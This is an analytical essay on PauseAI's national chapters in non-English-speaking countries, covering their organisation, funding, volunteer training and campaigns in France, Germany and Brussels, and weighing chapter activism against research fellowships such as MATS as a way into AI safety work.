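# National PauseAI chapters outside the English-speaking world as a way into AI safety

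## PauseAI and its national chapters

PauseAI is an international citizens' movement that asks governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. It now has a small paid staff, PauseAI Global, and volunteer national chapters in more than fifteen countries, most of them in Europe. The chapters campaign in their own languages, lobby their own parliaments and recruit mostly people who have never worked on AI.

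The worry behind PauseAI is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control, and a company that slows down alone expects a rival to overtake it. Some of the people running these companies share at least part of the worry. Yildirim (2026), in *Politicians to Humanity*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported it.

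### What a pause would stop

PauseAI asks for a treaty that forbids training the most capable general-purpose AI systems anywhere, with inspections to verify compliance and a standing body to enforce it. In its Federation Charter of March 2026, PauseAI (2026) says it is not against technology and does not want AI development to stop for good. Read literally, the proposed ban would not cover chatbots already on the market or narrow programs such as those that analyze medical scans.

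Nor does PauseAI ask one country to stop while the others carry on. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a long appeal for funds from June 2026, agree with the critics that a unilateral pause is no long-term answer. (Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and Matilda da Rui a member of the federation's staff. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, contributed to the text.)

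It is less clear when the pause would end. The charter says it would end once binding international safety standards are in place, while PauseAI's *About Us* requires proof that frontier AI is safe, plus democratic control over it. These conditions could be met years apart, since governments can agree on a standard long before anyone can prove that a system meets it. The difference hardly matters for recruiting volunteers, but it would matter a lot for drafting a treaty, which PauseAI mostly leaves to policy organisations.

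Fournes says openly that the pause is a means of building a constituency of voters who are organised around an issue and whom politicians can see and count. He argues that a movement needs one simple demand to gather around, and that a precise demand is harder for a hostile politician to co-opt. He thinks such voters would also be useful for other policies, such as red lines or an international AI agency.

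The case for a constituency starts from a meeting that goes well and leads nowhere. An expert briefs a member of the European Parliament, who is more or less convinced, and who then does nothing, because acting would cost her political capital and no voter has ever written to her about AI. da Rui and Fournes say they met a real instance in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They list five things that a pause would need:

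1. a public mandate visible enough that signing a treaty pays off politically;
2. agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI claims to work on the first, third and fifth, and leaves the other two mainly to experts and policy organisations.

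That division of labour is also why the chapters matter as a way into AI safety. The usual way in is field-building, which in AI safety means recruiting and training mostly researchers and policy specialists. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lists typical methods in *Field Building Projects*: workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources, all in support of the research community. A PauseAI chapter gives newcomers a different way to become active contributors. It needs people who can hand out flyers, run a meeting or write to a member of parliament.

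### From a Discord server to fifteen countries

Meindertsma put his job on hold in 2023 and started a server on the chat platform Discord. The name PauseAI came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published that March. The first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) confirms this location and the founding date.

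Growth after that was haphazard. Volunteers joined online and met on weekly calls, and occasionally one began handing out flyers or contacting politicians at home. Some of these one-person efforts became local groups and then national chapters, with their own weekly calls and Discord servers. Others ended when the one or two people running them got busy or moved away. Da Rui and Fournes compare the early years to a random walk, which seems fair, since much depended on whether a country happened to have one persistent volunteer.

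In May 2024, PauseAI coordinated protests in 13 countries on the eve of the AI summit in Seoul. When it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, it counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes reported more than 15 national groups and about 200 volunteer applications a month. These are all PauseAI's own counts, and they measure what the organisation produced rather than whether it changed what other people did.

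In February 2026 PauseAI named leaders for chapters in seven countries outside the English-speaking world: France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Czechia, Romania and Serbia. It also named leaders in Kenya and Nigeria, where English is an official language but many others are in daily use, and in Canada, which is partly French-speaking. According to da Rui and Fournes, volunteers founded a Belgian chapter within weeks of a training conference in Brussels that same month. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, counted sixteen national chapters in the spring, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, for which PauseAI had named no leader in February. The evidence is therefore strong for the first seven countries, and a Belgian chapter is probable, but the chapters in Italy, the Netherlands and Poland may be little more than a few people and a chat group.

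In June 2026 PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, only contacts and plans. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation according to both Fortune and PauseAI, although PauseAI still listed it among its national chapters in February 2026. Later that year PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's leadership, in an email that a recipient posted online under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI therefore has no chapter of its own in the United States or China, the two countries that lead in developing frontier AI.

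### Who decides what

PauseAI calls itself a federation, which is roughly accurate. Its central executive team consists of three paid directors, Fournes (chief executive), Irina Tavera (organising) and Jonathan Moody (communications). According to PauseAI, this team sets the strategy, allocates the money and chooses the themes of joint campaigns after consulting chapter leaders. A board approves the strategy, the annual budget and any major structural change, but stays out of daily business. An advisory council of experienced volunteers can argue with the executive team but must accept its decisions.

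A national chapter decides how to act on the joint theme in its own country and can also run campaigns of its own. According to PauseAI's guide for founders, it is responsible for national events, lobbying and press work. It typically has its own website, social media accounts and legal entity. The global team provides the sign-up system, flyers and other materials, coaching and small grants. In return, the chapter must follow PauseAI's communication and growth strategies, though it may adapt them to local conditions, and the global team monitors its progress. Volunteers run most chapters, but PauseAI Global pays a chapter director in countries it considers strategically important.

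A chapter starts as a local group, which the charter defines as an informal gathering in a city or country that wants to organise under PauseAI's name. The group needs approval from the national chapter's leader or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. To become a chapter, it has to show that it can sustain campaigns, keep a core team together and meet PauseAI's standards.

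PauseAI Germany has a routine for founding local groups. It first finds someone willing to lead, either among its existing volunteers or through outreach to AI safety circles. A full-time volunteer who looks after all the local groups then plans a first event with the newcomers, travels to their city, and helps them with flyers and online publicity. Afterwards the group joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tracks its progress in a table of performance indicators. The chapter also tries to ensure that the group can survive its founder's departure, since some early groups did not. It suggests topics and activities for meetings, but groups often try their own ideas, and the chapter reuses the ones that work.

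Every chapter in the PauseAI federation adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It may add to these documents but may not contradict them. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national chapter, and important ones go on to the communications director. Each chapter uses the name PauseAI under a brand licence that the global team can revoke.

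Revoking the licence is the strongest sanction available, but it would hurt some chapters more than others. A young group that lost the name would also lose its web page, its materials and most of its newcomers, while a chapter with its own legal entity, staff and paying members could keep nearly everything except the name. PauseAI seems aware of this, because it has been taking control of the internet domains and social media channels that chapters rely on, though it had not finished as of June 2026. The American case shows why the licence matters to the global team, since PauseAI could disown Elmore's leadership but the two organisations went on sharing a name.

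### The change of leadership

Much of this structure is recent. Until late 2025, around twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, with a different subset at each meeting, and decisions got lost in a sprawling Discord server. Volunteers led the working teams. By March 2026, a paid staff member was responsible for each team, and decisions counted only if someone had written them down.

Fournes took over as chief executive in December 2025, and Meindertsma moved to the chair of the board. Fournes had spent about ten years in machine learning, part of it in quantitative finance, before he joined PauseAI in November 2023. He then worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building up the French chapter, Pause IA. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* credits the chapter's protests with about thirty articles in the French press and describes Fournes as a regular guest on television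 and podcasts. Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at the animal advocacy group PAZ, succeeded him in France.

The appointment put the founder of one of the strongest chapters in charge of all the others, and the French way of working has since become something of a template. For example, Pause IA packaged its campaign around the G7 summit as a kit that other chapters can reuse. But it is too early to credit the new structure with much. As da Rui and Fournes themselves note, the chapters had planned most of the visible work of early 2026 before the reorganisation.

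### Money

According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI has done everything described so far on less than $600,000 in three years. Longterm Wiki gives a higher figure of $715,000 raised by December 2025. Both may be right, since PauseAI may not have spent all the money it raised. Either sum is very small for an organisation active on several continents, but neither includes the years of full-time work that people like Fournes did unpaid.

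Fortune confirms that the largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute. The legal recipient is Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation that has existed since February 2024 and has charitable status, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Other large donors have been hard to find. One commenter on the disendorsement email wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of grants in AI safety, had decided not to fund any advocacy, including PauseAI. PauseAI has not confirmed this.

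In June 2026 the global team had enough money to last until October. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, which would include starting chapters in Asia, and about $3.5 million to expand in every area. Soon afterwards Fournes reported a donation that would fund the team until roughly December. He wrote that PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if the money ran out.

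The movement was still active in the autumn. In September, when AI risk was suddenly all over the news, Fournes published an appeal to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians. He wanted governments outside the United States and Britain to act within their own borders and press Washington to join a treaty. On 21 November PauseAI's British chapter marched through London. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds of marchers, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the number at around 1,000. But a march in London is poor evidence about whether the global team can pay salaries in January. Four days after the march, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates used to run such a group and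 is clearly sympathetic to them, but PauseAI's own finances in June were consistent with that description.

The French chapter would probably manage best if PauseAI's global team shrank. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first self-sustaining chapter, with more than a hundred paying members, staff on its own payroll and ten new local groups between December 2025 and June 2026. One of PauseAI Australia's directors wrote that it doesn't need global money either, though it would miss the support. Germany is harder to judge because it relies on full-time volunteers, who can continue only as long as their savings last.

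The British chapter was in the weakest position of the larger chapters. Its director, Joseph Miller, said that PauseAI Global had so far paid all of its costs, about £100,000 a year, and could do so only until the end of June 2026. Under the federated model, Miller wrote, national chapters become distinct legal entities and raise their own funds. The British chapter was evidently still able to organise a march five months after that funding was due to end. The smaller chapters in Spain, Romania and Serbia have few if any salaries to lose, but without the global team they would lose small grants, ready-made materials and an experienced person to call.

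## Joining a chapter compared with training for research

Joining PauseAI takes a few minutes. A newcomer applies online, joins the Discord server and gets an invitation to the next video call. Whether they are still involved a year later probably depends on whether somebody finds them something to do. In its guide for local organisers, PauseAI recommends meeting each new volunteer individually, finding out what interests them, and ending the conversation with a role and a next step. The sample roles include writing to newspapers, planning events, speaking at other groups' meetings and arranging talks with legislators. The guide is geared towards the United States and refers to legislators in Congress, but the roles would work anywhere.

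In Germany, a volunteer can quickly reach a position of responsibility. The chapter sends an experienced organiser to help with a new local group's first event, so the beginner leading it has support during what is likely the most frightening part.

One software developer went even faster, according to his comment under the appeal by da Rui and Fournes. He started worrying about AI in 2025, mostly from listening to podcasts. In January 2026 he watched a recorded talk from PauseAI's first training conference and joined the Discord server. In February he went to the second conference, in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his worry. He quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March. His case is surely not typical, since people who volunteer briefly and then stop seldom comment on fundraising appeals.

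### PauseCon

PauseAI has held three training conferences, which it calls PauseCon. PauseAI UK ran the first in London in June 2025. It counted around 60 volunteers there, although its event page, *PauseCon London 2025*, lists 96 people as attending. Volunteers learned about community building, social media and digital organising, and finished with a protest. About 80 people from 15 countries came to the PauseCon in Brussels in February 2026, where PauseAI offered workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organising.

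The third PauseCon took place in London in September 2026. PauseAI's event page, *PauseCon London 2026*, lists 107 people as attending. If the page overcounts as much as the 2025 page did, about 67 people came, which would fit the 70 beds PauseAI had available. Training and lodging were free, but participants paid for their own travel.

According to da Rui and Fournes, participants in the Brussels conference had several projects going within weeks. These included the Belgian chapter, the largest AI safety events held in Czechia that year, and a group of volunteer lawyers looking into lawsuits over governments' negligence on AI risk. The German chapter also gained another full-time organiser. According to PauseAI UK, the first London conference energised the German chapter, which then organised a petition among professors, and led one participant, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the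 Brussels conference.

That is a lot for a few weekends, but PauseCon selects people who are ready to commit their time, and some of them would have founded something anyway. The lawyers' group is perhaps the most likely to have depended on the conference, because people from one profession had to find each other.

### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI calls its method of growth recursive organising. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach the people around them to do the work, and to help the best of them become leaders who teach others in turn. Da Rui and Fournes point to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement in this way. If organisers train on average more than one successor each before they leave, their number grows without the central team hiring anybody, but if the average is below one, it shrinks no matter how many people sign up. Da Rui and Fournes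 don't estimate this average, although the whole method depends on it.

PauseAI does cite a study of who turns up. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam published an analysis of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Three civil rights workers were murdered at the start of the campaign. McAdam compared applicants who went to Mississippi with applicants who withdrew. In PauseAI's summary, both groups believed in the cause, and they differed mainly in their personal ties to other participants and their earlier experience of organising, and less in the strength of their conviction.

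PauseAI has a similar problem, since presumably many of the people who apply to volunteer never do anything. But the finding only partly applies. McAdam studied people who already cared enough to apply, so conviction had little room to affect which of them took part, and it may still matter a great deal for who applies. Applicants with friends in a movement may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to those friendships. And a friend's company probably matters more when volunteers might get beaten up, as in Mississippi, than when they are handing out flyers outside a railway station, and the closest PauseAI equivalent to going to Mississippi is quitting a job.

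More importantly, the comparison only covers whether people turn up. It supports recruiting through friends and colleagues, but it is not evidence that volunteers stay or train successors.

It also suggests that PauseAI may lose people who arrive through a video or a web search, since they often know nobody in the movement and in that respect resemble the applicants who withdrew. The obvious remedy is to introduce newcomers to each other in person as early as possible. The software developer quit his job only after meeting other volunteers in Brussels, which fits this, but it is a single case.

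### The research route

People in France or Germany who want to train for research can start with ML4Good, a network of free bootcamps that began in France in 2022. *Spring '26 bootcamps* lists camps in both countries. For the autumn, ML4Good announced three nine-day camps in France with about 20 places each, one on technical work and two on governance and strategy. Teaching is in English. Accommodation and meals are free, but participants normally pay for their own travel. ML4Good also expected 10 to 20 hours of preparation for the spring camps. The technical camps are for people with some technical background, while the governance camps are more open. *ML4G is launching its first ever Governance Bootcamp*, the call for a European camp in July 2025, required no technical knowledge.

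MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of the selection process that appears to come from MATS (2026). MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows, or about one place for every eighteen applicants. The general application takes an hour or two. Candidates who pass it face reference checks, interviews, work tests and, for some mentors, coding tests, and the whole process lasts from December to early April, according to MATS.

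For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. It has raised the stipend to $19,200 for summer 2027. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international. About three quarters of fellows continue with a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Selection must explain part of this success, though, because a programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen will mostly take people who already had good prospects.

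### The case for joining a chapter

The argument for chapters as an on-ramp to AI safety goes roughly like this:

1. There are far fewer research places than people who want to help.
2. People can learn advocacy quickly.
3. Many worried people could do advocacy but not research.
4. Their advocacy adds something that would not happen without them.

Research places are scarce, at least at the level of MATS, although the shortage may be easing. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, and applicants it rejects can still apply to ML4Good or start with a course. But PauseAI also has a bottleneck. It gets roughly 200 applications a month, or about 2,400 a year, and the two PauseCons of 2026 had room for perhaps 150 people in total. That is about one place for every sixteen applicants, hardly better than MATS.

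Volunteers can hand out flyers without attending PauseCon. Still, da Rui and Fournes admit that newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in, although some chapters have room. The number of organisers available to call newcomers back limits intake, even though a Discord server can hold any number of people. This weakens the case for joining as an additional volunteer, but strengthens it for anyone willing to look after other volunteers.

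The basic tasks of advocacy are quick to learn once somebody has worked out how to do them. A volunteer in Australia, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and, by their own account, did terribly at the first meeting. Newcomers there now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can come to their first meeting. The same volunteer still feels unsuited to advocacy, both by temperament and by skill.

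In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht doubts that people outside the field have enough background to contribute productively on existential risk. Da Rui and Fournes reply that experts make the argument, while ordinary supporters show politicians that voters care, and for that purpose the number of letters matters more than their style. This seems right about letters, but it is less convincing about a volunteer meeting a sceptical parliamentary adviser alone. Da Rui and Fournes themselves expect that most of the people who talk to politicians directly will be seasoned volunteers.

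It is less clear how many people could do advocacy but not research. The software developer wrote that he could never have worked in AI safety, but ML4Good counts engineers among its best applicants, so he may have ruled himself out too early. A lack of technical training doesn't exclude anyone from governance work either. So the premise looks too strong if it is about ability.

Joining a chapter looks better than training for research when the comparison is about time, language and willingness to change jobs. A bootcamp takes nine days away from home, is held in English, and is usually followed by a career change. A parent with a steady job and rusty school English can't easily do that, but could attend a chapter meeting in German on a weekday evening.

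The best argument that the volunteers' work adds something is that often nobody else is doing it. At the Australian volunteer's first meeting, a politician's staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Another Australian, a maths teacher, concedes that fifty people close to politicians would achieve far more, but as far as the teacher can tell, no such people are making the case. An extra letter is therefore more valuable than it would be if many others were making the case, though it may still change nothing.

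### What it costs the volunteer

Chapters may also draw capable people away from research. PauseAI advises founders of national groups to look for members in effective altruism and AI safety groups, where one would also look for future researchers. Critics might point to Benjamin Schmidt, the co-leader of the German chapter. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), the 30-year-old gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. As a computer science student, he had thought that superintelligence was at least fifty years away and that others would deal with it if it ever became a problem. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, changed his mind about the timing, and he noticed that few others seemed to be dealing with it.

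Schmidt was not working on AI safety, so safety research lost at most a possible recruit. PauseAI's volunteers don't seem eager to draw researchers away from their work either. When a technical researcher commented that they would rather stay in research, a volunteer from PauseAI Australia replied that its meetings with politicians could not work without such research to point to. With numbers this small, the diversion probably does the field little harm, though it can be a large loss for a person who gives up a research career.

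Money is a bigger problem for most volunteers. PauseAI pays a stipend of €175 a month to people who give the global organisation an average of eight hours a week, for six months. That comes to about €5 an hour, and PauseAI says it is not a salary. Paid jobs are few, and the French chapter is the exception in paying its own staff. Elsewhere, full-time volunteering is mostly for people with savings or a partner with an income.

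How many volunteers stay is hard to find out. Until the first half of 2026, PauseAI had no way of counting who took part in its campaigns, and da Rui and Fournes report how many people apply but not how many leave. The closest thing to a retention figure is PauseAI UK's rough estimate that about 20 volunteers spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and maybe 100 take part fairly reliably when asked. That estimate doesn't show how many others joined and left. Da Rui and Fournes also don't report how many volunteers moved into paid safety work, so there is no figure to compare with the 75% that MATS reports.

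### Two people in Leipzig

Suppose Katrin, an invented tax clerk in Leipzig, has five free hours a week and no technical training. That is more than twenty hours a month, about seven times the threshold for being counted among the 20 or so most active volunteers in Britain. A chapter should be delighted to have her. If Leipzig has no local group, the German chapter might well ask her to lead one. She could apply for a governance bootcamp instead, but the preparation alone would take two to four weeks of her free time, she would have to use annual leave to attend, and she isn't looking for a new job. She should join the chapter, ask for a task at once, and reconsider if nobody has given her one after a month.

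Jonas, also a made-up example, is finishing a master's degree in machine learning. Applications for the next MATS summer fellowship open on 17 December 2026, and the first form takes an hour or two. Applying is worth the time even if his chance of getting in is one in eighteen, and his degree may improve the odds. He should also apply to ML4Good's technical camps. Meanwhile, he can help Katrin's group one evening a week without giving anything up.

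Dropping research to organise full-time makes sense for Jonas if he turns out to be unusually good at organising, or if he thinks there is very little time left. PauseAI wants to reach critical mass within two to three years, and a student who starts a fellowship next summer may only just be doing independent research by then. If Jonas expects to have ten years, research is the better bet. He could still join a chapter at 35, but a research programme may be less interested in him after years away from machine learning.

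## Campaigns around summits and elections, and what followed

Summits help chapters get press coverage because journalists are already writing about AI that week. A chapter with a few dozen active volunteers can't generate that interest whenever it likes. The responsible ministers are also all in one place, volunteers have a date to work towards, and chapters in different countries can make the same demand on the same day. Elections help because candidates want votes and are unusually willing to answer questions from strangers.

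Officials usually negotiate most of a summit's declaration in advance, so a protest on the eve of the summit may get into the news but comes too late to change much of the text. A chapter that wants to influence its government's position has to start writing to ministries and members of parliament months earlier.

Unplanned events may matter more than scheduled ones. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe sudden surges of public participation that only an existing movement can use. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for such moments. By June 2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos, and volunteers said the briefing helped them explain the news to others.

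PauseAI mostly reports what its campaigns produced, such as emails, signatures or turnout, and not what others did because of them. If a thousand people write to a minister and she then supports a treaty, the campaign may have persuaded her, or somebody else may have. In June 2026, PauseAI was still setting up a database to log the replies it gets.

The protests before the Seoul summit in May 2024 are a typical case. PauseAI says they took place in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway, but it gives no turnout and mentions no response from any government.

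### France

The French chapter, Pause IA, got its first big opportunity when the next AI summit took place in Paris in February 2025. It planned a one-day conference for the weekend before, with talks, debates, posters and a competition for young researchers. According to Pause IA's *Presentation Document*, the chapter wanted to bring together officials, researchers, journalists and citizens, present proposals such as its own project for an international treaty, and influence the discussions at the summit. It hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations.

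Da Rui and Fournes later credited the French chapter with the largest French-speaking AI safety conference to date. They presumably mean this one, but they don't say how many people came, and the field is so small that even a modest conference may have been the largest. PauseAI also coordinated protests in several countries, now including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and says they were larger than those before the Seoul summit. None of this had a visible effect on the summit. Its final declaration contained nothing like a pause, and the United States and Britain still declined to sign it.

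In the municipal elections of March 2026, Pause IA asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety. Mayors have no say in how companies train frontier models, but local candidates are easy to reach, and mayors matter in French national politics. Anyone who wants to run for president needs the signatures of 500 elected officials, and mayors provide most of them. According to da Rui and Fournes, the campaign drew national press coverage. They don't report how many candidates signed or whether any of the winners have acted on AI since.

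The sources contain even less about Pause IA's campaign around the G7 summit that France hosted in June 2026, with nothing on what it demanded or how many people turned out. The campaign produced a reusable kit that could still save a smaller chapter some work later.

The jobs campaign is the best documented of the French efforts. It was part of the federation's second joint campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts from people's worries about employment and leads on to the risk of extinction. Da Rui and Fournes list the French results as of June 2026:

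- a public survey that Le Monde reported on, and an opinion piece in the weekly Le Nouvel Obs;
- an estimated 1,000 or more emails to selected decision-makers;
- simultaneous demonstrations in three cities;
- six partner organisations and over seventy personal testimonies.

These are all outputs, and the press coverage is probably the most valuable, because editors had to judge it worth their readers' time. The emails are harder to interpret. Supporters sent them through Activoice, a tool that lets people write a personalised email to politicians in under a minute. If each supporter wrote to five politicians, 200 people would account for all 1,000 emails. A politician could also respond to an email about jobs by promising retraining courses, which wouldn't bring a pause any closer.

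The nearest thing to an effect in France was on the reputation of Luc Julia, a prominent sceptic about AI risk and an engineer known to the French public as a co-creator of Apple's voice assistant Siri. Pause IA publicly criticised his claims in detail. In a comment under the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, somebody who works with the French AI safety centre CeSIA wrote that Julia's credibility on the subject had notably declined. The commenter called PauseAI's analysis sound and said that an organisation like CeSIA would have found it difficult to publish, presumably because a centre that wants to advise the government can't easily attack well-known experts by name.

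This judgement is more useful than most of the evidence on the French chapter because it comes from outside PauseAI. However, the commenter is friendly to PauseAI and argues in the same comment that it deserves funding. Other people may also have contributed to the decline in Julia's reputation, and measuring that decline would take a survey or a count of his speaking invitations before and after.

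The French chapter, Pause IA, planned a November march in Paris around Donald Trump's trip to China, where he was due to travel on 18 November for the summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and a meeting with Xi Jinping. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, announced that the march would go from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November to demand an international treaty. In *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, published in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, the organisers asked the two presidents to agree to end the AI arms race and announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day. Both texts appeared before the march, so they don't show how many people came.

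The route was a clever way to make up for PauseAI's lack of chapters in the United States and China. French volunteers can't vote in either country, but they can walk between the two embassies in half an hour and give photographers a picture that makes the demand clear. It is still hard to see how a march in Paris would have changed what Trump and Xi discussed four days later.

The next obvious occasion for a campaign is the French presidential election in April 2027. Da Rui and Fournes mention no plans for it. If Pause IA kept a list of the mayors who signed its pledges, it could ask them to raise AI with the presidential candidates who ask for their signatures. That would at least give the municipal campaign a chance to have an effect.

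### Germany

The German chapter became known for an appeal, signed by professors, for an international agreement on AI safety. It collected the signatures before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), 153 professors signed, including Peter Scholze, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Da Rui and Fournes count 152, perhaps because one person signed late. The chapter publishes all the names, so this is one of the few PauseAI figures that anyone can check. A newsletter of the weekly Die Zeit covered the appeal, and national radio mentioned it several times.

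The professors may not support everything PauseAI wants, however. Da Rui and Fournes describe the appeal as a call on the government to support red lines, meaning agreed limits that AI developers may not cross. The chapter asks for a pause in a separate declaration, so a professor could sign the appeal and strongly oppose a pause. The 153 signatures are still useful, since a German minister can now support an agreement on red lines without looking eccentric.

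The chapter also lobbies the Bundestag, the German parliament. Da Rui and Fournes report that it had briefed more than 40 members by June 2026. By November, PauseAI Deutschland reported contact with the offices of over 100 members since January. That is about one in six of the 630 members, which is impressive for a chapter that depends on volunteers, but "contact" could range from an hour's conversation to a reply from an assistant.

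Even if a member of the Bundestag changed position, it would be difficult to attribute the change to the chapter. A German organiser wrote under the June appeal that the chapter works closely with ControlAI, a campaign organisation that also briefs politicians on extinction risk, and that both had just attended an event at the Bundestag. So far there has been little progress to attribute to anyone, and PauseAI Deutschland itself points out that the Bundestag has nothing comparable to the cross-party bill to ban superintelligence that reached the British House of Commons in September 2026.

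The same organiser mentioned a smaller opportunity in the AI security institute Germany was setting up, and thought outsiders could still make it more useful for a pause than its British counterpart. The institute seems like a better test of the chapter's influence than a treaty, because it will have a written mandate that anyone can compare with what the chapter asked for.

PauseAI Deutschland began holding rallies in Berlin only recently. In September 2026, just after the heads of large AI companies had warned of superintelligence, it held a rally that Walsroder Zeitung described as one of the first of its kind in Germany. On 1 November, the day before the federal government's Digital Summit, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate, by the chapter's count. They wanted Germany to work with other EU countries and partners such as Britain to start negotiations on an international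 AI agreement. The speakers included Schmidt, the safety researcher Alex McKenzie and the novelist Karl Olsberg, who wrote his doctorate on AI in 1988 and has published thrillers about it for twenty years.

Ninety people is a small turnout for a chapter with 15 local groups across the country. An average of six from each group would have reached that number, even if nobody else in Berlin had come.

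Between the two rallies, on 22 September, Chancellor Friedrich Merz co-signed a declaration at the United Nations on controlling frontier AI models. PauseAI Deutschland mentions the signature but does not claim credit for it, and nothing in its account links the chapter to Merz's decision. The September rally is unlikely to have prompted it, because governments rarely agree on a joint declaration within a week. By 4 September, before the rally, Merz's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had also proposed an international AI authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

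The appeal and the briefings are slightly more likely to have influenced Merz, since they started months earlier. Perhaps a member of parliament passed something on to the chancellery. But by September Merz had many other reasons to worry about AI, including warnings from the companies. Good evidence of influence would be a government paper that repeats wording from the appeal, or an official who says the appeal mattered.

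The declaration has at least been useful to the chapter, because politicians will find it harder to dismiss a demand based on something they signed. At the November rally, the chapter quoted Merz, Wildberger and President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had spoken in Beijing about setting limits on AI, and demanded that the government act on their words.

### Campaigns across borders

PauseAI also ran its first federation-wide campaign around the New Delhi summit, with twelve chapters taking part. Da Rui and Fournes report thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and thousands of petition signatures, and call the campaign a successful test of their infrastructure. That seems a fair and modest description, because they make no claim about what the representatives did. If "thousands" means 5,000, the representatives in each country received an average of about 360 emails between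 them. That might be enough for a few of them to notice, if the emails went to a short list, but it would be unlikely to make them worry about losing their seats.

The smaller chapters probably gained the most from the campaign. Da Rui and Fournes say the chapters in Spain and Romania had launched only their first or second meaningful initiative, and a joint campaign gives such a group a message, a tool and a deadline. But the paper doesn't break the figures down by country, so a few large chapters may have produced most of the emails.

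PauseAI and the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář hosted the conference at the European Parliament in Brussels, also in February 2026 and around the same time as PauseCon, to reach politicians directly. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, gave the keynote, and the panellists came from four political families. Aides and journalists attended, as did eight of the Parliament's 720 members, including Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament as co-rapporteur.

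According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led Benifei to suggest extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the act. They say the code would move towards conditional restrictions on developing systems above certain levels of capability. If he pursued this, it would be the closest any European legislator has come to PauseAI's demand after one of its events. But in another account from within PauseAI, he spoke of extending the code to systems that companies use internally, which would be useful but wouldn't stop anyone from training a more capable model.

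In either version, Benifei made a suggestion at a conference about AI risk, where people tend to say things that please their hosts. He may have held the view before he arrived. Da Rui and Fournes do not report that he later proposed the change in Parliament or pressed the European Commission for it, either of which would count as an effect.

At the same conference, the MEP Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support. Her request was more discouraging than Benifei's suggestion and perhaps more informative, since it means she didn't yet see a constituency behind PauseAI.

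### London as a comparison

The PauseAI campaign most likely to have had an effect was in Britain, where the group's chapter published an open letter in 2025 to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty policymakers signed the letter, and Time magazine covered it. According to da Rui and Fournes, the press report that broke the story revealed that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

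Google may have planned to do so anyway. But the complaint concerned one practice at one company, and outsiders could see whether it changed. The French and German campaigns have mostly asked governments for a treaty, and any influence they had would be spread over years and hard to trace.

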